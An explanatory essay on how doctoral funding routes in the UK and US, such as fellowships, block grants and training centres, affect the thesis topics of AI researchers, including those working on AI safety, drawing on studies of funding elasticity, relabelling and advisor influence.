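# How doctoral training funding steers which problems AI researchers work on

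## How is a PhD in AI paid for, and where can the payer influence the topic?

A PhD, or doctorate, is the degree that trains people to do research. A student spends several years working on an unsolved problem and writes up the results as a thesis, which must make an original contribution to knowledge. An experienced academic, called an advisor or, in British universities, a supervisor, guides the work. In artificial intelligence (AI), students spend most of their time reading papers, writing code and running experiments.

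Governments pay for a large share of AI PhDs. Some have begun to fund doctoral programmes in AI safety, expecting this to produce more research on the subject. Funders seldom choose a student's thesis topic themselves, though, and how much they influence it depends on how the money reaches the student.

### How long it takes and what it costs

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds British university research in engineering, mathematics and computing, pays students for three to four years. EPSRC (2021) noted in a review of its doctoral funding that US doctorates take longer and that US students do far more teaching and marking. The 2,595 people who finished US doctorates in computing in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the programme (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, *Computer and information science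 research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*).

Someone has to pay for the student's living costs (through a stipend), the university's fees and the research itself. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body over EPSRC and the other research councils, sets a minimum stipend of £21,805 and a fee of £5,238 for 2026-27 in its *Guidance for training grant holders*. In the US, about 85% of the 2024 computing graduates had received tuition remission, so they did not pay the full fees themselves.

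Computing can be hard to fund from a training grant. EPSRC expects universities to provide ordinary office equipment, including computers, and its training grants can also pay for project costs, but an experiment on a large language model may need far more computing than these cover. The student then depends on the advisor's other funds, a university cluster or a company's willingness to help, and whoever owns the machines probably has some say in what runs on them.

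### How much of the field one funder reaches

EPSRC is the largest single funder of doctoral students in its subjects. In a 2021 review, it reported spending about £200 million a year on them and funding about a third of them, though the review also gives a slightly lower average of 27%. Universities fund 24%, and 23% pay for themselves. EPSRC concluded that it could not change doctoral education across the sector unless other funders joined in.

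UKRI figures show that EPSRC spent £225.3 million in 2024-25 and supported 10,895 students, of whom 1,992 were new. Compared with 2015-16, a peak year in which it spent £182.2 million and took on 3,210 students, spending was 24% higher in cash terms and the intake was 38% lower. Some of the fall is due to timing, because only 42 of the 65 training centres in the latest round recruited in 2024-25. Students have also become more expensive, with the minimum stipend up 40% since 2021-22, and universities under financial strain could not keep up the extra places they had once helped to pay for.

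These counts leave out students at UKRI's AI training centres, which UKRI records under a separate heading with other cross-council programmes. That heading accounted for 148 new students and £26.6 million in 2024-25.

The US government also pays for many computing PhDs, and much of this money reaches students through their advisors' research grants. In *Federal Funding of Doctoral Recipients*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2017) linked survey answers to payment records and found that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency for basic research, heavily supports PhDs in computer science.

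### Four routes from the funder to the student

In a **research assistantship**, an advisor wins a grant for a stated piece of research and pays students from it to do the work. Of the people who finished US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, 58% named a research assistantship or traineeship as their main support. The advisor outlines the topic in the proposal and the funder approves it, often before the student has arrived. The student can still choose an advisor and shape the work where the grant leaves room. Kaushik (2022), in *Improving Graduate-Student Mentorship by Investing in Traineeship Grants*, objects that this ties a student's training to the advisor's funding, and wants federal agencies to pay for training separately, partly to give young scientists more intellectual freedom. His memo is advocacy, but the dependence it describes follows from paying students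 out of their advisors' grants.

Teaching is the other common way to earn a stipend in the US. It was the main source of support for about a fifth of people who earned doctorates in 2024, across all fields, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*. A department that pays a student to teach has no particular interest in what the student's thesis is about.

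A **portable fellowship** goes to the student. The best-known US example is NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship. Under the NSF rules for 2026, applicants submit a two-page research plan no later than their first year of graduate school. Winners get $37,000 a year to live on and $16,000 a year towards fees, for three years, and can move to another university after the first. Georgia Tech's *NSF GRFP FAQ 2026* (2026) explains that they must also keep to their stated field for that first year but may switch afterwards. The student therefore chooses the topic early and can revise it. The award includes no separate money for experiments, so a fellow who needs a lot of computing still has to find an advisor willing to supply it.

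The payer's chance to influence the topic comes when it selects the winners. In 2025 NSF made only 1,000 awards in April, about half the usual number, and added 500 in June. *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF's 2025 GRFP Awards*, a preprint based on the published lists of winners, found that the June batch excluded the life sciences entirely, although they had drawn the most applications, and that the competition favoured AI and quantum science. A year later NSF made a record 2,599 awards, 103 of them in AI or machine learning, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. Total awards grew by 73% and AI awards by 17%, so AI's share fell from about 6% to 4%, although the article cites the 17% rise in calling AI a big winner.

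NSF can also restrict which fields are eligible before anyone applies. It removed one field and several sub-fields from the 2027 fellowship competition, according to its *Additional FAQ*. Zhang (2026) reports in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* that NSF expects to make only 1,500 awards that year. Eligibility rules limit the fellowship's influence on AI more firmly, because only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can apply, and 58% of those who finished computing doctorates in 2024 were on temporary visas.

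The **block grant** is a distinctively British way to fund PhDs. EPSRC gives universities a sum for doctoral students and lets them decide what the students will work on, within broad disciplines. These grants, formerly called Doctoral Training Partnerships, are now "landscape awards" under UKRI's *Doctoral training investment framework*. UKRI's *Doctoral landscape award investments* puts EPSRC's awards at £300 million across more than 40 universities. In 2021 EPSRC described allocating the money by a formula based on the research grants each university already held. The council therefore steers these PhD places only indirectly, through its earlier decisions about which research to support.

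A university may well set a PhD topic before it chooses the student. For September 2026, the University of Exeter offered up to 16 EPSRC-funded places and told applicants to choose from a list of projects, according to its *PhD and Research Degrees* page. Another university could invite good applicants to propose their own projects.

A **themed cohort programme** gives the payer the most control over the general subject. The UK version is the Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT), which recruits a cohort of students each year to work on a set theme and trains them together. UKRI now calls new ones "focal awards". EPSRC names areas or challenges in a call for proposals, university teams submit competing plans for a centre, and reviewers choose among them. Students find their own projects within the theme, either when they apply or after they arrive, depending on the centre.

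A centre's theme has to last a long time. EPSRC opened its call in April 2018, and the first students began in October 2019. Most centres had money for five intakes of four-year students, so the last students, who started in 2023, will finish around 2027 on themes that date from 2018. In that round EPSRC funded 75 centres from its ordinary budget and another 16, all in AI, from extra money.

About a tenth of EPSRC's doctoral spending went to studentships funded jointly with companies. The company defines the project, picks the university and adds at least a third to what EPSRC pays, which gives it more control over the thesis topic than sponsors have under any other arrangement. UKRI has since put more than £40 million into industrial and focal awards for over 320 students from 2026, with AI among the subjects.

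### Safety, alignment and capabilities

A funder that wants more *safety research*, meaning work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, has to be able to recognise it. Such research ranges from showing that autonomous vehicles are safe to studying advanced language models. For example, a student might work out how much simulated and real driving it takes to show that a self-driving car will notice a pedestrian in fog.

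*Alignment research* is the part of safety research aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For a thesis, a student could look for a way to train a language model to report that a task is unfinished when it would otherwise report success. *Capabilities research* is meant to enable AI systems to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. A thesis that halved the computing needed to train a model of a given quality would be a clear example.

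A student writing a thesis on training a language model from people's ratings of its answers may want a model that does what its users mean. A company may want the same method because such a model sells better. The experiments would be identical, so one could accurately classify the thesis as either alignment or capabilities research.

All three definitions depend on what the work is meant to do, which an outsider cannot always tell from a thesis title. This leaves room for relabelling, where researchers describe work they would have done anyway in terms that fit a funder's theme. Official categories are not much help either. For example, NSF's count of 103 fellows in "AI or machine learning" could include all the theses above.

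### Five steps from money to a changed field

Suppose a government pays for 100 PhD places in AI safety. The effect of the money is the difference it makes to what those people do and to what the field looks like. Some of that effect can be lost at each of five points. The table shows how many of the 100 places remain after each one, using two invented loss rates, a fifth and three tenths of what reached that point.

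| Step | How the effect leaks away | Left after losing a fifth each time | Left after losing three tenths each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money creates places | Someone else would have paid for the place | 80 | 70 |
| Places attract students | The student would have done a safety PhD on other money | 64 | 49 |
| Students get topics | The thesis is on something else, or is relabelled | 51 | 34 |
| Graduates take jobs | The first job lies outside safety research | 41 | 24 |
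| Jobs set later research | The work moves to another subject | 33 | 17 |

If a fifth of the effect is lost at each of five steps, about a third remains at the end (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33). At the UK minimum rates for 2026-27, four years of stipend and fees come to about £108,000 per student, before research costs. If a third of the places make a lasting difference, each lasting addition to safety research costs about £330,000.

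Real losses are unlikely to be so even. If four of the steps each kept 90% and the fifth kept only 30%, about 20 of the 100 would remain. Doubling the weak step to 60% would double that result, while raising one of the others to 100% would increase it by only about a ninth. A funder therefore needs to know which step is weakest. Ideally it could also influence that step, but it has usually stopped paying graduates by the time they take jobs.

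The multiplication can understate the funder's effect in two ways. The first factor can exceed one, because companies and universities sometimes add their own money to a public grant to fund extra places. The multiplication also counts only people who stay, although a safety paper remains in the literature even if its author later works on faster chips. EPSRC's students published an average of 1.4 papers each during the doctorate.

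## Does public money change how many people take a PhD and what they study?

A government that pays for 100 PhD places may add fewer than 100 PhDs, because some of the students would have found other funding. In the US, this shortfall appears to be small. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, collected data on nearly everyone who has earned a US doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) since 1950. They found that the federal government was by far the largest source of support and that each extra trainee it funded added roughly one graduate.

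The study relied on differences in when and by how much federal agencies changed their support. Suppose an agency that mostly supports physicists cuts back while one that mostly supports biologists expands. If physics then produces fewer PhDs relative to biology, the change in funding is a likely cause. Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would not have shown whether funding affects the number of PhDs, since governments often fund fields that students already want to enter.

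The authors also published counts of graduates by technology area, including AI, and by who had supported them. But their one-for-one estimate is for STEM as a whole, and it could be too high for AI. If an agency expands its AI funding just as companies and students are becoming more interested in AI, some of the new PhDs would have happened anyway. Some students who take funded places in AI might otherwise have done doctorates in fields such as physics, so they add to the number of AI PhDs but not to the country's total. A funder that only wants more AI safety researchers may not mind this. A bigger problem for such a funder is that a department whose advisors are already full can take on a funded student only by turning someone else away.

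A count of funded trainees could also understate the effect of research grants, because grants pay for equipment and staff that help students on other funding.

*Federal Research Funding and STEM Education* (Cook, Ghose and Khmelnitskaya, 2026) estimated that federal research grants generated 27.4% of STEM doctorates at 200 US research universities between 1971 and 2016. It used a triple-difference design, which compares changes over time across both universities and fields. This helps rule out other explanations, such as a university growing in every subject or a subject growing at every university. The effects were concentrated in biology and engineering, so computing may differ. The 27.4% is a share of all these doctorates, so it can't be converted into PhDs per funded place without knowing how many of the graduates the grants had paid for.

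The second study, *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026), examines a funding cut. The US Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of university research until 1970, when political pressure began to drive its spending down by nearly two-thirds. The study found that the number of PhDs fell as a result, so other funders evidently did not replace all the lost places.

If one-for-one is about right, little of the effect of public money is lost at the first of the five steps, and the factor for that step is closer to 1 than to the 0.7 or 0.8 in the invented examples.

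### Money, advisors and applicants

Money can add PhDs only if there are students to take the places and advisors to supervise them. The US National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) shows that US universities awarded around 2,500 computing doctorates in 2013 and more than 3,900 in 2023. The study committee found no shortage of qualified applicants and concluded that departments would admit more students if they had the funding and the faculty to train them.

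Undergraduate numbers support this. Over the same decade, the number of new computing majors at universities that award doctorates more than doubled, from about 22,000 to 52,000, while the number of doctorates rose by only about half. The committee thought that either interest in PhDs does not follow the job market the way interest in undergraduate degrees does, or PhD programmes cannot expand quickly. Both could be true. Many of the new undergraduates wanted well-paid jobs that do not require a doctorate.

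An earlier boom shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of money. Computing doctorates stayed at around 1,000 a year from 1997 to 2003, then climbed to almost 2,200 by 2008. The government had increased funding for cybersecurity and information technology and created new fellowships, but the dot-com crash had also made industry jobs scarcer, and more students were arriving from China and India. The National Academies committee lists all of these as likely causes and does not try to separate their effects.

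The shortage of places varies by department, because many applicants consider only the most prestigious ones. In 2017 the top fifth of computing PhD programmes by prestige had about half of all grant-funded computing graduate students. The committee suggests that less prestigious departments may have room for more students. A funder could probably add places there quite easily, but for AI safety it would first have to check that someone in the department could supervise the subject. If no one could, paying for a new faculty post might achieve more than paying for another ten students.

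Extra places also take years to produce graduates. The committee put the median computer science doctorate at 7 years in 2023. That is longer than the 5.7 years given earlier because it counts from the start of graduate school, which for many students is a master's degree. The committee expected a jump in admissions in 2024 to produce extra PhDs in about 2029 or 2030. It also warned against growing too fast, because when a field trains more people than it can employ, its graduates end up with low pay and long spells in temporary research posts.

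### Cuts since 2025

In the US, by contrast, some universities had reduced or paused PhD admissions by June 2025 in response to federal cuts, according to Ars Technica's *Science PhDs face a challenging and uncertain future* (2025). ITIF's *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 54% for the 2027 financial year. The same request would cut the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most US medical research, by 10%. Congress sets the final budgets and often departs from such requests.

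Cuts to research grants affect students even if nobody intends to train fewer of them. GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, reports that 69% of full-time, government-supported graduate researchers in 2021 were funded by research grants. An advisor who loses a grant, or fears losing one, may decide not to take a new student that year.

Graduation numbers will not show the damage from funding cuts for some time. The US produced just under 46,000 science and engineering PhDs in 2024, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reimagining STEM Doctoral Training*, and most of those students had started well before the cuts. Surveys give an earlier signal. In *Before the Exodus*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) found that barely half of the young scientists they surveyed expected to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. These are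 intentions, and people who are angry about cuts may not act on them.

One researcher told Undark (2025) that smaller PhD classes might not be bad for academia, which has few permanent jobs, and that a master's degree is enough for most jobs elsewhere. Another warned that a sudden contraction could be hard to reverse. The second concern seems more important for AI safety, because the field needs advisors and today's students would supervise the next ones.

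Applicants may also become scarcer. By October 2026, graduate enrolment in US computing programmes had fallen. Most of these students are taking master's degrees, so the drop does not show that PhD numbers have fallen too. But it weakens the National Academies committee's finding that applicants were plentiful, which rests on earlier data. If good applicants ran short, extra money would add fewer students and would mostly help departments compete for the same ones.

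### Have US fellowships tilted towards AI?

A government can also change the mix of subjects while the total shrinks. NSF's main fellowship competition favoured AI in 2025, but AI's share of the awards fell in 2026.

Even a strong tilt would have affected few people. The 103 fellows in AI or machine learning in 2026 were equal to less than 3% of the number of computing doctorates awarded each year, which is more than 3,900. NSF could have doubled the number of fellows without much changing what AI students overall work on.

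NSF can also steer students through grants that let a university train a group of them on a theme. NSF describes one at the University of Texas at Austin on responsible and ethical AI, which brings together computer scientists, roboticists and others. Such a grant specifies a subject much more narrowly than a fellowship in "AI or machine learning" does.

### What it costs to move an established scientist

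The best-known estimate of what it takes to change a researcher's topic comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when NIH offers money for work on a particular subject.

Scientists usually propose their own projects to NIH, but sometimes NIH issues a "request for applications", which names a subject, sets money aside for it and has its own panel of reviewers. Every scientist can see the request and decide whether to apply. Some already work on the subject, while others would have to change direction, so Myers could compare how much their decisions depended on the money and on how far they would have to move from their current work.

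To measure distance he used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It compares the text of a scientist's earlier papers with the text of the call. For each topic, the algorithm gives a document a weight that rises with how often the topic comes up in it and falls with how common the topic is in the literature. It then multiplies the two documents' weights for each topic and adds up the results:

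similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

Here *j* is a topic, *f* is how common it is, and λ depends on how often the topic occurs in the document. Each of the two weights contains the square root of 1/*f*, so their product contains 1/*f*. Other things being equal, a shared topic that is 100 times rarer than another adds 100 times as much to the two documents' score. Sharing the name of an obscure virus therefore adds much more than sharing the word "cell".

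Myers then modelled the decision to apply. In the model, a scientist weighs the money on offer and the likely number of competitors against the effort of entering, which depends on how far the call is from their earlier work. The model includes competition because a generous call attracts more rivals, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning. Leaving competition out would underestimate scientists' interest in money.

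How closely a scientist's work matched a funding call mattered far more than money. An early version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the cost of moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

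A standard deviation is a small change in topic. In his online appendix, Myers describes a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a very similar next project, while a DNA vaccine for monkeys against a relative of HIV would be a project of average similarity. The scientist would need about four times the funding to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue vaccine, although most outsiders would call both projects vaccine research on monkeys.

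A targeted call mainly attracts people who are already close to its subject. A call for alignment research, for example, would probably attract people who already train models on human feedback, but few who design faster chips. Targeted calls may still be worth their extra cost, because Myers found that the scientists who answered them were more productive.

The figure could be too high for a popular subject. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in the agency's funding, and a gap often exists because scientists don't much like the subject. Congress has the opposite influence on the calls, since it tends to ask for research on diseases where there are scientific opportunities, but NIH dilutes its requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016-17, for example, Congress asked for work on the virus, and NIH put a Zika vaccine into a broader call that also covered drug-resistant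 bacteria.

AI researchers may also need less money than medical researchers to change topics. A piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000 and be useless for a different kind of experiment. Someone who switches from making language models faster to making them more honest can keep the same computers and much of the same code. They still have to learn a new literature, and they lose some of the benefit of their existing reputation. Nobody has produced an equivalent of Myers's figure for AI.

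His price covers only the decision to apply, not how long a scientist will stay with the new subject. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) goes a little further, comparing the papers of scientists who won grants with those of similar scientists who did not. After the award, the winners' papers moved closer to the subject of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, a US agency that seeks out scientists new to clean energy, and smaller for NSF's general calls. Government money can therefore move established scientists to some extent, especially if the funder sets out to attract newcomers, though whether they stay after the grant ends is a separate question.

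### What happens to research when public money goes away

Cuts also change the kind of research that people do. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) followed about 18,000 people on research grants at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017. It compared researchers whose narrow field had suddenly and temporarily lost at least 40% of its federal funding with researchers whose field had no such cut. The two groups had been on similar paths beforehand, which makes it more likely that the cut caused the later difference.

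Researchers in the fields that lost money published about 15% fewer papers, and the drop was mostly in more basic and more highly cited work. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, although the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of the average rate, with the biggest drop among graduate students and recent PhDs.

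Babina and colleagues think the main reason is that companies replaced part of the lost money. In fields with any private funding, that funding rose by 29% after a cut. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish and use their results, while company contracts often give the sponsor rights over them. Over 40% of the patents owned by private firms went to the company that had paid for the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

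Something similar could well happen in AI, where companies have a great deal of money to spend on universities. In 2004 the US government cut the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's spending on university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, and gave the growth in corporate funding as one justification. If companies filled a gap in public funding for AI safety, work that helps sell a product would probably survive better than, say, a study showing that a widely used safety test does not work.

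That is an extrapolation, however. The study counted papers in PubMed, a database of medical and biological research that leaves out most AI work. It also measured how basic and how open the research was, but a safety thesis could be either basic or applied. The results are about what happens when funding disappears, and new public money would not necessarily have the opposite effect, particularly if companies kept paying for the work they already sponsored.

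### Are students cheaper to redirect?

If moving an established scientist to a new topic is so expensive, paying for students instead seems sensible. A new student has no laboratory to re-equip or reputation to lose, and usually hasn't chosen a thesis topic. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction in *Producing and Steering Researchers*, noting that new students are choosing a specialism for the first time, whereas Myers's scientists would have to give one up.

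Students often change fields when they apply for a PhD. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 PhD applications to one large US public university from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 38.5% were for a different field from that of the applicant's last degree. Many of the changes were to a related field, such as from electrical engineering to computer science.

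Universities were slightly less likely to admit applicants moving to a new field. For an average-sized move, the chance of an offer fell from 15% to 14.2%, after allowing for grades and other differences. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove most of the penalty, but this result was not statistically significant on the main measure.

Changing fields was a greater disadvantage once students had enrolled. At any given time, those who had made an average-sized move were 10.7% less likely to graduate than those who had stayed in their field. This matters for a programme that pays for exactly four years, as many UK ones do, because a student who needs longer may run out of money. But the students who moved published about as much as those who stayed and received about as many citations. Established researchers who change fields usually do worse on both, so this is some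 evidence that moving early does less harm. The comparison slightly favours the students who moved, because the university had already rejected many of the applicants it thought least likely to cope.

Xiang and colleagues did not study the effect of offering students money to change, so their results cannot be compared directly with Myers's price. They also studied changes of discipline, and a computer science graduate who writes a thesis on alignment in a computer science department has not changed discipline. Most of the people a safety programme is meant to recruit may be in this position. The penalties are more relevant to a programme meant to recruit philosophers or physicists.

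The closest thing to an estimate of how much money it takes to draw a student into a field again comes from energy research. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) presents early estimates of how US Department of Energy spending affects the number of PhD theses on each energy technology. The effect of this spending is hard to isolate because the department spends more on technologies that look promising, and students choose those technologies for the same reason.

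The authors avoid this problem by using disagreements between the department and Congress. Each year the department requests an amount for each technology, such as solar or wind power, and Congress grants more or less. In 2011, for example, Congress paid for a programme on unconventional fossil fuels that the department had not proposed. Such gaps may depend more on a powerful senator's home state than on the science. The authors predict each technology's budget from the request and from which parties are in power, and treat the rest as close to random. This works only if Congress knows no more than the department about which technologies are about to advance quickly.

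They find that 10% more money leads to roughly 2% to 4% more theses on a technology. Doubling the money would raise the number of theses by 15% to 32%. Each additional thesis costs $3 million to $6 million, which looks expensive. Myers's extra $1 million a year would come to $4 million over four years.

The two figures measure very different things, though. The energy budget pays for equipment, professional researchers and national laboratories, with PhDs as a by-product, and only about half of the department's research money goes to universities. A funder that pays for PhD places directly avoids most of this other spending: four years of a UK student's stipend and fees come to about £108,000. Also, $4 million only slightly changes what one of Myers's scientists studies, while a new thesis may bring a new person into the subject. The energy estimates are also preliminary, and the authors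 ask whether their method is convincing.

Students are plausibly cheaper to redirect than established researchers, but nobody has shown this by offering both groups money to switch to the same subject. It is probably most true of students who can take their funding to an advisor already working on safety. A student paid from an advisor's grant usually works on whatever the grant is for. To redirect that student, the funder would first have to redirect the advisor, which is the expensive kind of move Myers measured.

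### When only the words change

All the evidence on whether public money changes what people study has the same weakness. Researchers judge the topic of a piece of work from its text, and a student or scientist who wants a funder's money has a reason to change that text.

Dugoua and colleagues count a thesis as energy research if its title or abstract contains a term from their list, such as "photovoltaic". A chemistry student on a general grant who studies how electric charge moves through a crystal might describe the crystal as a semiconductor. On a solar energy grant, the same student could do the same experiments and mention solar panels in the abstract. The count of solar theses would go up by one, and the funder would appear to have changed the student's topic.

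Even without any such temptation, the words are an imperfect guide. The authors tested their list on patents, which have official classification codes to check against. Of the patents the list picked out as energy patents, 62% were energy patents according to the codes. The list found only 36% of all the energy patents.

Relabelling can make a modest effect look large. Suppose students write 40 theses a year on AI safety and a government then pays for 20 more places. A few years later the count reaches 60, a rise of 50%. But if 12 of the 20 new students would have done the same experiments anyway and called them "robust machine learning", only 8 of the theses are new work, a rise of 20%.

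More sophisticated measures of similarity do not solve the problem of relabelling. Popp and colleagues compare scientists who won grants with similar scientists who did not, which rules out many other explanations but not this one, because the winners are the ones with a reason to use the grant's language in their papers. Relabelling could partly explain ARPA-E's larger effect if its grantees have to work harder to show that they are doing something new. In Myers's study, scientists who describe old work in new words would appear to have moved further than they did, so the true price of getting them to move would be even higher than the estimate.

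AI safety is especially open to relabelling because so much ordinary AI research can be described as making systems safer. A thesis on why image classifiers fail on blurry photographs might count as computer vision in one department and as safety in another. But a student who starts calling their work safety research may go to safety workshops, meet other people in the field and choose a different second project as a result. A funder cannot see that from the title of the first project, and would have to check whether the experiments differed from those the student would otherwise have run.

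## How far does the advisor decide the topic?

*On the shoulders of students?* (Larivière, 2011) describes a survey of 104 graduate students in Quebec. Science students usually chose an advisor before a thesis topic, while students in the humanities and social sciences usually chose the topic first. Supervisors had helped to define the research project of more than 92% of the students, and of 95% in engineering and applied science. That help could have been anything from handing over a ready-made problem to talking a student out of one experiment, so these figures don't measure how much influence the supervisors had.

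The advisor's equipment narrows the choice of topic, as do the terms of any grant that pays the student. An advisor with a large computing cluster can let a student train models from scratch, while one without will probably suggest small models or theory. Advisors also know better than new students what someone can finish in four years, so a student who wants to prove that a language model will never deceive its users may be advised to test one method of detecting one kind of lie instead.

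Advisors also have something to gain from keeping students' topics close to their own. Larivière cites research finding that academics in the natural and medical sciences who supervised students on projects related to their own work published more than those who did not.

### How students find an advisor

The most detailed accounts of this choice come from physics. Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2024) interviewed 40 first- and second-year PhD students in the US for *Modeling when and how physics PhD students search for a research group*. Before starting the PhD, 13 knew exactly what research they wanted to do, 12 had settled on a branch of physics and a type of work, and 15 had broad interests. Many of the firmer interests came from undergraduate research projects, before doctoral funding could have affected them.

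Of the 40 students, 23 worried about funding. They did not know whether a group could pay for them, or expected to compete for its few funded places. This worry was more common among students who joined a group in their second semester or later (15 of 22) than among those who joined earlier (8 of 18).

An advisor's finances can affect a student's topic. *Inequities and misaligned expectations in PhD students' search for a research group* (Verostek, Miller and Zwickl, 2023) describes two students it calls Brianna and Alex. Brianna wanted to study astrophysics and chose a department with four astrophysicists. The first had taken on a new student the day before she asked. The second made her wait from June to September before telling her he had no funding, and the other two also turned her down for lack of money. She ended up with a professor who had taught her electromagnetism and found her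 a project with some connection to astrophysics. Alex won a fellowship, stopped worrying about funding, and joined the lab he wanted in the summer before his PhD began.

The fellowship was only one of Alex's advantages. He had already spent a summer doing research at the same university, and one of his parents had a science PhD. The two cases were also chosen because they differed so much. Still, if Brianna had had her own funding, it would have removed the obstacle that three of her four astrophysicists gave as their reason.

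Many students choose with little idea of what the work involves. In *Physics PhD student perspectives on the importance and difficulty* (Verostek, Miller and Zwickl, 2023), which draws on 20 of the same interviews, 11 students felt they knew too little to understand what professors were researching, or had not known some areas existed. One looked through research descriptions for phrases she liked, such as "topological insulators". A programme with "AI safety" in its name might attract some applicants in the same way.

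Students also give up topics to avoid particular advisors. Nine of the 13 women and non-binary students had ruled out groups because they doubted that the advisor would treat people well, compared with one of the seven men. Two women left projects they loved after learning of misconduct allegations against their advisors, and both moved to topics that interested them less. If a department has only one advisor in AI safety, a student who leaves that advisor would probably have to leave the subject or the university.

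### How close theses are to advisors' papers

In *The impact of research independence on PhD students' careers*, Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin measured how close theses across France were to advisors' work. They collected STEM theses from 1995 to 2013 that had an abstract in English. They then removed students whose advisors had published nothing in English during the PhD, and people whose names were too common to match to their papers, which left 46,774 students.

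A neural network turned each abstract into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that abstracts with similar meanings had similar vectors. The authors compared each thesis with every paper that the advisor had published during the PhD, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(t, p) = (t · p) / (|t| × |p|)

Here *t* is the vector for the thesis and *p* is the vector for a paper. A thesis's topic similarity is its highest score, because an advisor may have several lines of research and the thesis only has to match one. A score of 1 means identical content. Scores can in theory go down to −1, but scientific abstracts have so much in common that most of the highest scores fell between 0.75 and 1.

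*Research independence* (2024), a later revision of the study, gives the example of a professor with two students. One wrote a thesis on how pressurised tubes buckle, which scored 0.942 against the professor's paper on inflatable tubes. The other modelled the growth of marine organisms on offshore structures and scored 0.848 against the same paper. The two students' standardised scores imply that the average thesis scored about 0.93, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The second student's thesis was therefore about two standard deviations further from the professor's work than average.

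Most theses were close to something the advisor was working on, and they grew closer between 2004 and 2013. But a high score does not show who chose the topic. The advisor may have assigned it, or the student may have picked that advisor because of it. The difference matters to a funder because a different advisor would have meant a different thesis in the first case, while in the second the student would have looked for another advisor in the same subject.

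### Similarity and later careers

About half of the French students (51%) went on to an academic career, defined as publishing at least one paper with an academic affiliation within five years of the PhD, and 8% applied for a patent. Students with one standard deviation more similarity were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have an academic career and 0.57 percentage points less likely to apply for a patent.

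Among students who stayed in academia, those whose research was closer to their advisors' did better on several measures. One standard deviation more similarity went with 0.23 more citations per paper per year, compared with an average of 3.04. These students were also 1.7 percentage points more likely to work abroad and 1.4 percentage points more likely to work in the US. It is not clear that they published more papers.

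The revised version covers 42,630 theses from 2004 to 2013 and finds a weaker link between distance from the advisor's topic and an academic career, about 1 percentage point per standard deviation. It leaves out papers from the first year after the PhD because these often report thesis work. The quarter of students closest in topic to their advisors were over 3 percentage points less likely to stay in academia than everyone else, and among the rest, greater distance was associated with little further difference. The link appeared in mathematics and in medicine, biology and chemistry, but not in engineering or physics. Neither version reports computing separately, so it is unclear how well either figure applies to AI.

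These are associations, because nobody assigned students to topics at random. A confident student may insist on a topic and also impress a hiring committee. A famous advisor may attract students who want to continue the advisor's work, and then use foreign contacts to find them jobs. The authors adjusted for the advisor's papers, citations and number of co-authors, and for whether the student had published, but they could not measure talent or ambition.

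The results for people who stayed in academia may be biased in another way. If having their own topic helps some weaker students get a post, those students would lower the independent group's average citations even if independence had no effect on anyone's work. But this could explain only a small part of the gap. In the revised version, a one-standard-deviation increase in independence was associated with a 1 percentage point increase in the share who stayed, from a base of 49%. Even if none of the extra people were ever cited, average citations would fall by only about 2%, compared with the actual difference of 8%.

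### Does it pay to leave the advisor's topic?

Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, studied 11,289 new biomedical faculty members in the US, trained by 5,632 advisors, over their first ten years of running their own research. Those whose work overlapped more with their advisor's were more likely to win the main NIH grant for independent projects, published more papers and received more citations. Their papers were no less likely to take the field in a new direction. The researchers think advisors pass on skills that are hard to write down and most useful on the advisor's own subject. Everyone in the sample already had a faculty post, so the study cannot show whether overlap helps people get one.

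*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) reached almost the opposite conclusion. The study followed nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. According to *What does a great mentor actually give you?* (2026), a blog post about the study, the most successful scientists worked on original topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, a publication of his business school, that mentees should use what they have learned to break new ground. The study measured success by prizes, membership of the National Academy of Sciences and similar honours, which very few PhD graduates ever receive.

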